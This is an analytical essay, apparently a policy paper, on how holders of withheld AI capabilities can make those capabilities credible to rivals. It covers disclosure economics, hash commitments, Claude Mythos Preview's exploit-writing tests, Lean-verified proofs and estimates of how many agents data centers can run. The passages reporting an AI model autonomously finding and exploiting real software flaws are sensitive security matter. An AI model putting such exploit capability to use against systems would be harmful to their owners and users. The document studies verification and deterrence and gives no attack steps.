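Reducible costs, which a state pays up front but can recover by fielding the system, can make a claim of capability believable, but they are less convincing the more firmly the state intends to hold back. Suppose a state spends 6 units on training operators and would recover all of it if it fielded the system. A bluffer has no system to field, so it loses the full 6. A capable state that sees an even chance of fielding its system expects to lose only 3. If it puts that chance at one in ten, it expects to lose 5.4, nearly as much as the bluffer,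 so the spending is weaker evidence that it has the capability.

Preparation can also look like a decision to attack. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to get ready for casualties. Quek counts this preparation as a reducible cost. He notes that the report was among the key intelligence the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. The signal worked because it made war look closer. A holder that wants to be believed both capable and restrained would have to worry that its own preparations might make an attack look closer too.

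Holding a model back is an even weaker signal of capability. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner interpreted Anthropic's early decision to delay Claude until another company had released a similar product as a costly signal of caution. Delay costs a company revenue if it has a good model, but a company with no such model loses nothing by claiming to withhold one. The signal therefore costs a bluffer less, while Spence's condition requires it to cost a bluffer more. Withholding can show caution only to people who already believe that the model exists.

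Capability is easier to verify than intention because part of it is a fact that outsiders can check. Spence borrowed the political scientist Robert Jervis's distinction between signals, which people can alter, and indices, such as age, which they cannot. A model's ability to break into a well-defended network is closer to an index, because its developer can change it by further training but not just by wanting to look stronger. How quickly the holder could deploy the model is partly fact and partly forecast. Whether the holder would deploy it after a provocation is an intention, which no test of the model will reveal.

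### Evidence that a rival can check

Verifiable disclosure means giving the rival evidence that it can check and that nobody can forge. The evidence need not be costly to produce. In the example above, the bluffer's cost would rise from 14 to infinity, while the capable holder's cost might be close to zero.

If proof is free, people can draw conclusions from silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in separate work the same year, showed that sellers with verifiable information would then disclose it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, explains why using students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. Employers will assume that a silent student has 2.9 on average, so everyone above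 2.9 will want to reveal theirs. The average among the silent then falls to 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 will want to do the same. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst student has no reason to disclose.

If rivals knew that the holder of a capability could prove its strength without giving anything up, they would take silence as a sign of weakness, so nearly every holder would disclose.

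Proving an AI capability is rarely free. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) studied what happens when disclosure has a cost, *k*. Suppose the holder's capability *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the holder wants the rival's estimate of it to be as high as possible. If the holder proves its capability, the rival's estimate is *x* and the holder's payoff is *x* − *k*. If it stays silent, it avoids the cost, and the rival's estimate is the average capability of all silent holders.

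Stronger holders gain more from proof, so there will be a threshold *T* above which holders disclose and below which they don't. The silent ones are spread evenly between 0 and *T*, so their average is *T*/2. A holder exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

T − k = T/2, which gives T = 2k.

With k = 0.2, only holders above 0.4 disclose. A holder at 0.5 is left with 0.3 if it discloses, compared with 0.2 if it stays silent. A holder at 0.35 would be left with only 0.15, so it stays silent and lets the rival underestimate it. Higher costs change the picture considerably:

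| Cost of disclosure (k) | Threshold | Share of holders that disclose | Rival's estimate of a silent holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | none | 0% | 0.5 |

For a withheld AI capability, *k* is mainly the loss from leakage, which occurs when evidence of the capability helps others reproduce it or defend against it. For example, the holder might have to reveal a software flaw that its target would then fix. When leakage would do serious harm to the holder, silence is not strong evidence of weakness, because rivals know that even a strong holder would have good reason to stay silent. Rivals are right to be suspicious when a holder could prove its strength at little risk but declines to do so.

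Disclosing a secret can do its holder less harm as the secret ages. In the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu uses this to explain why companies sometimes delay news, since the threshold for disclosure falls along with the harm. An AI holder might likewise prove a capability once its competitors have nearly caught up, when it has little left to lose but the proof would also deter less. Better tests also make silence harder to sustain. In *Discretionary Disclosure*, Richarson (2001) summarizes Verrecchia's later result that the threshold falls when the information is more precise.

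Disclosure leaves holders worse off on average. With k = 0.2, 60% of holders disclose and lose 0.2 each, an average loss of 0.12 across all holders, but the rival's average estimate is 0.5, the same as if nobody disclosed. Smith notes that a firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. Spence's workers have a similar problem. If the two groups are equally large and nobody gets an education, everyone earns 1.5, which is more than either group keeps when education is the signal. It may therefore be sensible for a state to adopt a policy of silence before it knows how strong it will be, provided it can keep to the policy when it has something impressive to show.

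### When silence may not mean weakness

In the simple model, every holder loses the same amount from leakage. Smith reports that this assumption is commonly criticized, and the criticism applies to AI because the most capable systems probably have the most valuable secrets. Suppose the loss is 0.8*x*² instead of a fixed *k*. After disclosing, a holder at 0.9 keeps about 0.25, while a holder at the very top keeps 0.2. The rival's estimate of a silent holder can settle at about 0.22, in which case the holder at 0.9 discloses and the one at the top does not. The silent group then contains the weakest holders and a few of the strongest. Smith describes a related result by Alfred Wagenhofer, in which a firm discloses only moderate values because very good news would prompt someone else to harm it.

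A holder may also be silent because it has nothing it can show. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye studied firms whose managers might not have the relevant information, and Smith points out that the model also fits a manager who has it but can't convey it credibly. Let *p* be the probability of this. If capability is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and disclosure is free, the threshold works out at

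T = √p / (1 + √p).

With p = 0.25, holders below one third stay silent and can't be told apart from holders that have no evidence. AI developers could easily lack evidence, since a developer may have a capable model before anyone has built a good test for what it does. A rival that had never suspected the program would draw no conclusion from the developer's silence.

All of this assumes that the evidence cannot be faked, and Jovanovic warned that his conclusions seemed to depend on that assumption. If a developer can stage a demonstration or choose which test results to publish, part of the disclosure becomes cheap talk again.

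### When customers and investors are also listening

The models above have one sender and one receiver, but a company's other audiences can raise the amount a bluffer is willing to spend. In the earlier example, the signal costs a capable company 4 and a bluffer 14. Either company gains 10 if rivals believe it, so the bluffer doesn't send the signal. But if the same announcement also raises the share price or sells a product, and that is worth another 6, the bluffer gains 16 for a cost of 14 and makes the announcement too. Rivals are therefore right to discount an announcement that also serves as advertising, even if it was expensive.

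Other audiences can also make bluffing more costly. Smith mentions audits and the threat of lawsuits as reasons investors can trust some disclosures. If the bluffer expected to lose 8 from investor lawsuits over a false statement, its cost would rise to 22 and the signal would separate the two companies again. So a specific factual claim in a document for shareholders deserves more weight than the same company's description of its model as powerful, which would be hard to prove false in court.

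Product announcements can also reach governments the company did not have in mind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. These military researchers consistently connected the company's capabilities with the power of the American state. The American government may therefore gain or lose credibility from announcements it did not write. *Decoding Intentions* suggests that compatible messages from governments and companies can reinforce each other, though officials may misread them without the right technical context.

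Competitors' reactions also depend on what the news implies for them. Smith distinguishes news about one firm's own advantage, such as lower costs, which tends to make competitors cut back, from news about the whole market, such as strong demand, which tends to make them expand. Proof that a company has a lead nobody else can match might discourage competitors, but they could use proof that a new training method works to decide where to invest.

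A holder can avoid some of these problems by approaching the rival privately, as Spain did when it gave its nuclear study to Kissinger. When customers and investors don't hear the claim, the rival has less reason to suspect a sales pitch, and the holder can limit who learns from the evidence. But a private claim also commits the holder less, because few people will know if it turns out to be false. Privacy therefore works better for evidence the rival can check for itself than for a bare promise or threat.

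## Demonstrations that show results but not the system

A holder can try to prove what its AI system can do by publishing something the system produced while keeping the system hidden. The best result for this purpose is hard to produce, easy to check and doesn't reveal how the holder produced it. For example, finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone who sees the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. If the number has hundreds of digits, finding the factors is enormously harder, but checking them is still easy. The factors are also the same no matter how they were found.

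Bluffers can't send the same signal if the result is hard to produce, and a rival who can easily check the result doesn't have to trust the holder. If the result also reveals little about the method, the holder loses little by showing it.

In 2026 AI developers published two kinds of results that partly fit this description: mathematical proofs and flaws in widely used software. The proofs fit it better, but the software flaws are much more relevant to what a rival would fear.

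### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public because the model was so good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published the same day, describes the company's own tests in detail.

The best-known test used flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found these flaws, and Firefox's developers had already fixed them. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the software should prevent. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded 29 more times.

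Another test covered roughly a thousand open-source projects. The models tried to make the software fail at about 7,000 points, and the researchers graded each failure on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program.

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source test: crashes at the two mildest levels | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
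| Open-source test: complete control of the program | 0 | 10 |

A rival with enough skill could repeat the older model's half of the test, because Opus 4.6 was on sale and the Firefox flaws were no longer secret. The rival would have to take the newer model's results on trust.

The old flaws that the model found in real software are better evidence. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another flaw was 16 years old and in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, allowed a stranger on the internet to take complete control of some servers. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found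 this flaw and wrote a working exploit for it with no human involvement after the first request.

These results come close to the ideal. The software's public history shows how long each flaw had gone unnoticed, a measure of difficulty that Anthropic could not fake. The software's maintainers could confirm that each flaw was real, and describing a flaw reveals almost nothing about how Anthropic trained the model.

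But the vulnerabilities Anthropic described were a tiny part of the thousands of serious ones it claimed to have. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so the company could not responsibly describe the rest. It hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. That is useful evidence about the undescribed vulnerabilities, but Anthropic paid the contractors, and outsiders could not inspect their work.

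### How the hash commitments work

For some of the evidence it had to keep secret, Anthropic published hash commitments. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Anthropic used a version of a standard function, SHA-3, whose output is 56 characters long. The procedure has five steps:

1. Anthropic writes a report on a vulnerability, or saves a working exploit, as a file.
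2. It runs the file through SHA-3 and publishes the resulting string.
3. It tells the software's maintainers about the flaw and gives them time to fix it.
4. It publishes the file itself, no later than 135 days after telling them.
5. Anyone can run the published file through SHA-3 and compare the result with the earlier string.

If the strings match, Anthropic must have had that exact file when it published the first string, because changing a single character would have produced a completely different one. Publishing the string doesn't help attackers, because nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from it. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string either, which would take on the order of 2¹¹² attempts for this version of SHA-3.

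A holder that copies the method should add random characters to the secret file if it contains only a short, predictable sentence. Otherwise, a rival can hash likely guesses until one matches. The holder also needs someone else to record when the string appeared, because a company could alter the date on its own website but not the copies that other people had saved.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash commitment shows nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". Even after Anthropic publishes a file, the match proves only that the company had it on a certain date. It doesn't prove that Mythos Preview produced the file, let alone that the model worked unaided. Human experts could have written the same report, or the company could have bought the exploit from someone else.

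A dishonest holder could also publish hundreds of hashes and later release only the files that made it look good. Anthropic made this harder by listing 15 hashes, stating what kind of flaw each one concerned, and promising to publish every file. The deadline was August 20 for any flaw it had reported by April 7. Its post shows all 15 as hashes and does not indicate that Anthropic has published any of the files. The only edit the post records, on April 9, updated the list of authors. One of the 15 concerns a cryptography library flaw that became public on the day of the announcement, so outsiders could learn about that flaw but could not check the file.

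Until the holder opens it, a hash commitment is therefore a promise of evidence. It constrains the holder a little, since failing to produce the file would be embarrassing. But it would do little to help a state convince a rival quickly, and a state could never open its commitments publicly if it wanted to keep its exploits usable.

### Partners as witnesses

Anthropic also let selected organizations use the model. Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing flaws in important software, started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software got access too.

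Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) they sent to it and $125 per million it produced. The company promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. In October it moved the participants into an expanded program in which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access.

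These partners are good witnesses in some ways. They know their own software, they could see whether the model found real flaws in it, and their reputations would suffer if they endorsed a fraud. Google also sells competing models. But Anthropic chose the partners and gave them something valuable, and Google and Amazon, another partner, had invested in Anthropic.

At first the partners could not say much either. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic had users sign confidentiality agreements that kept them from sharing findings. It loosened the rules in May. An Anthropic spokeswoman said that partners had originally asked for the agreements, according to Tech Brew. They had good reason to keep unfixed flaws in their products private, but a rival could learn little from partners who were not allowed to share what they found.

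Sharing the model with defenders also gives a rival less to fear. The model can no longer exploit the flaws that partners fix, so the demonstration lowers L, the harm that fielding the system would do. This matters less if the model can keep finding new flaws faster than people can fix the old ones.

Some security results can be demonstrated without secrecy or selected witnesses. In July 2026 Anthropic published papers on cryptographic weaknesses it had found with Mythos Preview, including an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. It had told HAWK's designers in June. Any competent cryptographer can check an attack like this on paper, and publishing it does less immediate harm than publishing an attack on a system already in wide use.

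### Proofs by unreleased models

Mathematical proofs are even easier to check. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician writes every step of a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. People still have to check that the code states the right theorem, but they don't have to follow the argument.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mills reports that he used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They had checked four things:

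- Experts had carefully examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement and not a subtly altered one.
- Several checking programs, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted every step.

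Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the university's computers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that an independent checker accepted the nearly 1.5 million declarations the results depend on. He also published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks.

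Nobody needed to understand the proof to do this. Two days after the release, Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no one, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. A prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." By November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had reduced the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

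The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock market debut, and Maier notes that the timing drew comment. Alpöge rejected the cynical interpretation. The timing has no bearing on whether the proof is correct, because anyone can check the proof without knowing why Anthropic published it.

The proof also reveals a lot of new mathematics but very little about the model. Nobody can work out from Lean code how a company trained its AI or how much compute it used.

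OpenAI has demonstrated its unreleased models in a similar way. In October 2026, it released hundreds of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 results, 42% of which came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI had already withdrawn three and repaired 14 others. Hundreds of results are better evidence about a system than a single success, although a rival should put more weight on those that a computer has checked.

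Even a proof in Lean may not support everything its publisher says about it. OpenAI announced in September that an internal model had solved a version of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so the computer had checked a different argument from the one people were reading.

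### Fighter aircraft flown by AI

Military demonstrations are closer to the use that a rival would fear, but much harder to check. In April 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI system had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. DARPA said the safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not need to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say who won.

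In May 2024 the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the aircraft while AI flew it, again with a safety pilot on board. This was a signal of the kind Spence described, because an air force that knew its system was unreliable would have expected a greater risk of killing a senior official. The safety pilot reduced that difference in risk, so the flight showed that the Air Force trusted the AI and the safety pilot together.

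In 2025, Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German defense company, let an AI system called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter in three tests between late May and early June. Centaur maneuvered for long-range combat and signaled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real aircraft. These tests also had a pilot on board and no live weapons.

A foreign government watching these flights could confirm that an aircraft had flown. It could not easily tell whether software was in control, how often engineers had rehearsed the maneuvers, or how the system would handle an enemy who did something unexpected. For that, it would have to rely on the air force and the companies, all of which gain from looking advanced. The flights leaked almost nothing about the software, partly because they gave outsiders very little to check.

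Unlike a mathematical proof, test flights are also visible preparation for combat, so they may raise *u*, the rival's estimate of the chance that the capability will be fielded without provocation.

### What a skeptical rival could object

A holder chooses what to publish, so the rival may see only a few lucky successes out of many attempts. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, remarked on the "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" that came with Anthropic's announcement. Carlini and colleagues are fairly open about how they selected their results. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because the run was one of a thousand that together cost just under $20,000. In another test, the model chose 40 known flaws in Linux and tried to write exploits for them. More than half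 of the attempts succeeded, and the researchers wrote up the two they thought showed the model at its best.

Selective reporting matters less when a bluffer could not have produced even one success, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But it still hides how often the system succeeds. OpenAI's October release is more useful here because Leech and colleagues could compare the 372 results with the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, which gives a success rate of about 9%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had reported 45%.

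Whether 9% is enough depends on what the holder wants to do. Suppose an AI system has a 9% chance of breaking into any one network, and that the attempts are independent. Against 30 networks, the chance of getting into at least one is

1 − 0.91³⁰ ≈ 0.94.

That would frighten a government that has to defend all 30, but a government worried about a single network could reasonably ignore the same system.

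Hidden human help is a harder problem, because a finished result looks the same whoever did the work. For the Riemann proof, the volume of code is some evidence of automation. The timeline in Alpöge's note covers about six weeks, so the code grew by an average of roughly 400,000 lines a day, faster than any team of people can write. But the volume isn't evidence of who had the ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length. In it, Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Quanta Magazine judged that the result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have needed an expert guide.

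OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute over how it was produced. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether his and Alpöge's private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had informed the company's work. The proof alone can't show whether they did.

Developers sometimes report how much people contributed. Anthropic says that when Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, the people involved encouraged it but "wrote no mathematics and no Lean" beyond one line stating the theorem. In the browser tests, Mythos Preview found the initial openings by itself, but Carlini and colleagues say that staff then worked with it to make two of the exploits more severe. Such admissions make the rest of an account more believable, but they are still the developer's own claims.

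A full record of what a system did is the best evidence that it worked alone, but it is also what a holder most wants to hide, because competitors could learn from it. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of OpenAI's results came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. One compromise is to show the record to a few outsiders. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave its transcripts to the academics who created one hacking benchmark so they could verify the results.

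Human help may also matter less to a rival than to mathematicians arguing about credit. If a state's hackers can use an AI system to break into power grids, the victims are harmed regardless of how much of the work the hackers did themselves. Human help does limit the scale and speed of attacks, though, because a state has few top hackers and can't copy them as it can a model.

Staged conditions are easier to detect if the holder describes the test properly. Carlini and colleagues disclose that the Firefox exploits worked against a test version without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer, so the 181 successes are not 181 ways to take over an ordinary user's machine. Their two Linux examples needed a setting that most well-protected machines disable. Even after several thousand scans, the model could not turn any of the Linux flaws it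 found into a working attack from outside the machine.

A holder can answer the suspicion of staging by working on a problem that someone else chose. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis more than 150 years before Claude existed, and Anthropic had no way to make it easier. A rival could also set its own challenge, such as a new mathematical problem or a copy of a program with a flaw that only the rival knows about, and demand an answer within a day. The holder could not have prepared for it, would have little time to bring in experts, and would risk failing in front of the rival. Agreeing to the challenge would itself be a credible signal, since a bluffer would be much more likely to fail.

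None of this shows that a system can operate reliably by itself for weeks against an opponent. There is some evidence about duration and scale. The Fermat project took 11 days of largely autonomous work and produced 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic. Shepherd reports that in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, the successful group ran roughly 10,000 agents at once and reached a proposed solution in 88 hours. These are real achievements in coordinating many agents, but the agents could fail repeatedly and waste only compute. An intruder in a foreign network may get only one chance. If an operation takes 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of working, all of them will work only about 36% of the time.

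The agents also had an unusual advantage because a computer could check their work. Lean rejects a wrong proof immediately. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on a type of software flaw partly because automated tools can confirm it with near certainty. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, the results that are easiest for a rival to check are also the easiest for AI to produce. There is no such immediate test for deceiving an alert defender or judging how a government will react to an attack, so a rival should be slow to infer those abilities from a proof.

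Published failures can make later claims more believable. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it made progress on a related problem. By November the company had a proof, so a rival still relying on the August report would have badly underestimated what Anthropic could do.

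## What compute holdings tell a rival

A mathematical proof or a newly found software flaw can show that a holder's AI system is good at something, but not how many copies the holder could run at once. A rival can estimate that number from the holder's compute, the most visible part of a latent capability. The chips fill large buildings that use a lot of power, and they cost so much that companies have to tell their investors about them. Quartz (2026) put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $413 billion in 2025, with $600 billion to $700 billion projected for 2026.

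### What outsiders can see

The research group Epoch AI finds and measures AI data centers using satellite images, local permits, company statements and sometimes drones. According to its *Methodology*, cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories. The group estimates a site's power mainly from its cooling. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this the group calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), and a permit listed almost exactly the same figure.

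The method sometimes fails. It first gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI now expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A government with its own satellites and spies could probably do better.

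Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest site in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the matching rise in computing power at 2.6-fold, so a rival that tracked only computing power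 would underestimate how many more agents the holder could run.

Counting megawatts alone would be even more misleading. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that this data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 170 MW of computing hardware. That is 18% of Colossus 2's electrical power, but Epoch AI estimates that the site has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing power.

### From megawatts to agents

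A rival can turn a site's power into a number of simultaneous agents with a simple formula:

agents = (power ÷ power per chip) × (tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent)

Consider a hypothetical site with 1,000 MW for computing, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips:

1. **Power per chip.** SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the complete Abilene site can hold about 400,000 chips of this class. Its current 824 MW appears to be close to the final figure, since Epoch AI's estimate for one of the eight buildings implies about 840 MW for all of them. Each chip therefore accounts for roughly 2.06 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and networking, and 1,000 MW would support about 485,000 chips.
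2. **Tokens per second per chip.** Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates what 3.4 million GB200 and newer GB300 chips could produce when running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The answer depends on how much text the model has to take into account for each reply. With 25,000 tokens, which is typical of AI agents writing software, the chips could produce 6 billion tokens per second, or about 1,760 each.
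3. **Tokens per second per agent.** The same analysis uses 35, a rough minimum for acceptable service.

The site could then run

(1,000,000 kW ÷ 2.06 kW) × (1,760 ÷ 35) ≈ 24 million agents.

That is about 50 agents per chip, and a separate test supports it. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that replays real coding sessions, including pauses for tool use, and measures how many agents a system can serve at a given speed. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip at 30 tokens per second each, equivalent to about 49 at 35 tokens per second. The close agreement is partly luck, because the benchmark used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

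NVIDIA also gives a figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, which would mean 61 million agents at the hypothetical site. But Artificial Analysis measured only the power used by the chips and their memory, not by other processors, networking or cooling. A rival who multiplied that figure by a whole site's power would overestimate the number of agents by a factor of two or more.

A holder would probably want to use its best model, which needs more compute. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the chips expected by the end of 2027 could run. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could run 1.9 billion agents, which could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. With the most capable models, the agents could work only as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees. The same chips would therefore run 11 to 57 times fewer agents, or about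 one to five per chip.

| Model and text per reply | Agents per chip | Agents at a 1,000 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 8,000 tokens | 168 | 82 million |
| Kimi K2.6, 25,000 tokens | 50 | 24 million |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000 tokens | 4 | 2 million |
| Most capable models | 1 to 5 | 0.5 to 2.5 million |

The highest figure is more than 160 times the lowest, entirely because of differences in tokens per second per chip. An error in the site's power would usually change the result by a factor of 1.4 or less. The speed of each agent matters somewhat more, since an agent working alone has no user waiting for it, so the holder could run it slowly. Forkast gives 91,507 agents per megawatt of chip power at 20 tokens per second, about 1.5 times NVIDIA's figure at 30 tokens per second.

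A rival that can't identify the holder's chips will also be very uncertain about how many agents they can run. In the benchmark, Nvidia's previous-generation H200 ran 1.4 agents per chip, compared with 57.5 for the GB300. So a rival would learn more from finding out which chips and model the holder uses than from a sharper photograph of the roof.

### What the estimate is good for

The lowest figure in the table is half a million agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project used roughly 10,000 at once, so a single site of this size could run about 50 such projects simultaneously. Compute is therefore unlikely to limit an operation by a leading holder.

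The estimate is more useful for judging a smaller holder. The European Union plans "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, according to SiliconANGLE. If the processors were GB200-class chips, one gigafactory could run about 5 million agents on an open-weight model like Kimi K2.6, or 100,000 to 500,000 on a top model. That would make Europe's claim to have a fallback for foreign AI more believable, at least in terms of hardware.

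Compute also affects how soon a holder could deploy a system on a large scale. Even the fastest builders need many months to turn empty land into a working data center, though Epoch AI notes that the largest sites take under two years. A rival that finds no data centers, and no sign that the holder rents any, can reasonably expect some warning before large-scale deployment. But it can't rule out a small operation, because running 10,000 agents would take about 21 MW at one agent per chip and only 0.4 MW at 50 per chip.

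### Why chips are weak evidence of ability

The amount of compute a company holds doesn't show how good its models are. At the end of 2025, Meta owned chips equivalent to about 2.3 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up in frontier AI. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.19 million H100 equivalents. But in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capability index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

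Compute holdings are a weak signal of capability partly because a bluffer pays the same price for chips as a capable holder. A credible signal has to cost the bluffer more, but the price of a data center depends on its size, not on what the buyer can do with it. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of computing at $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for construction. Such a purchase is therefore better evidence of the holder's wealth than of its capability.

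After the purchase, a developer with a good model can earn more from each chip, which creates some separation between strong and weak developers. But a company without a good model can rent its chips to a company that has one. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. An investment in chips that looks ruinous for a company with a weak model may therefore be sensible.

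A rival also can't tell from the chips whether their holder can run autonomous systems well. Artificial Analysis found that its results varied significantly with software and server configuration, and it saw configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily. Those differences reflect only skill at serving a model efficiently. Keeping thousands of agents working toward one goal inside a hostile network takes other skills, which photographs of a data center can't reveal.

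It is also hard to tell how many of the chips the holder could reassign. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing about 3.4-fold. Anthropic had already cut customers' quotas at peak hours. A state could order companies to hand over compute in an emergency, but customers would notice the outage, and a rival might take it as a sign that an attack was coming.

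### The commercial alibi

Most of the world's AI chips are used for ordinary business. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of global AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and other uses, such as choosing posts and advertisements on social media.

This is convenient for a holder that wants a latent capability, because customers pay for the chips and the holding costs the state little or nothing. The holding also gives a rival no special reason to fear an attack, so it hardly raises *u*, the perceived chance of unprovoked fielding. Japan has had a similar advantage from its civilian nuclear industry.

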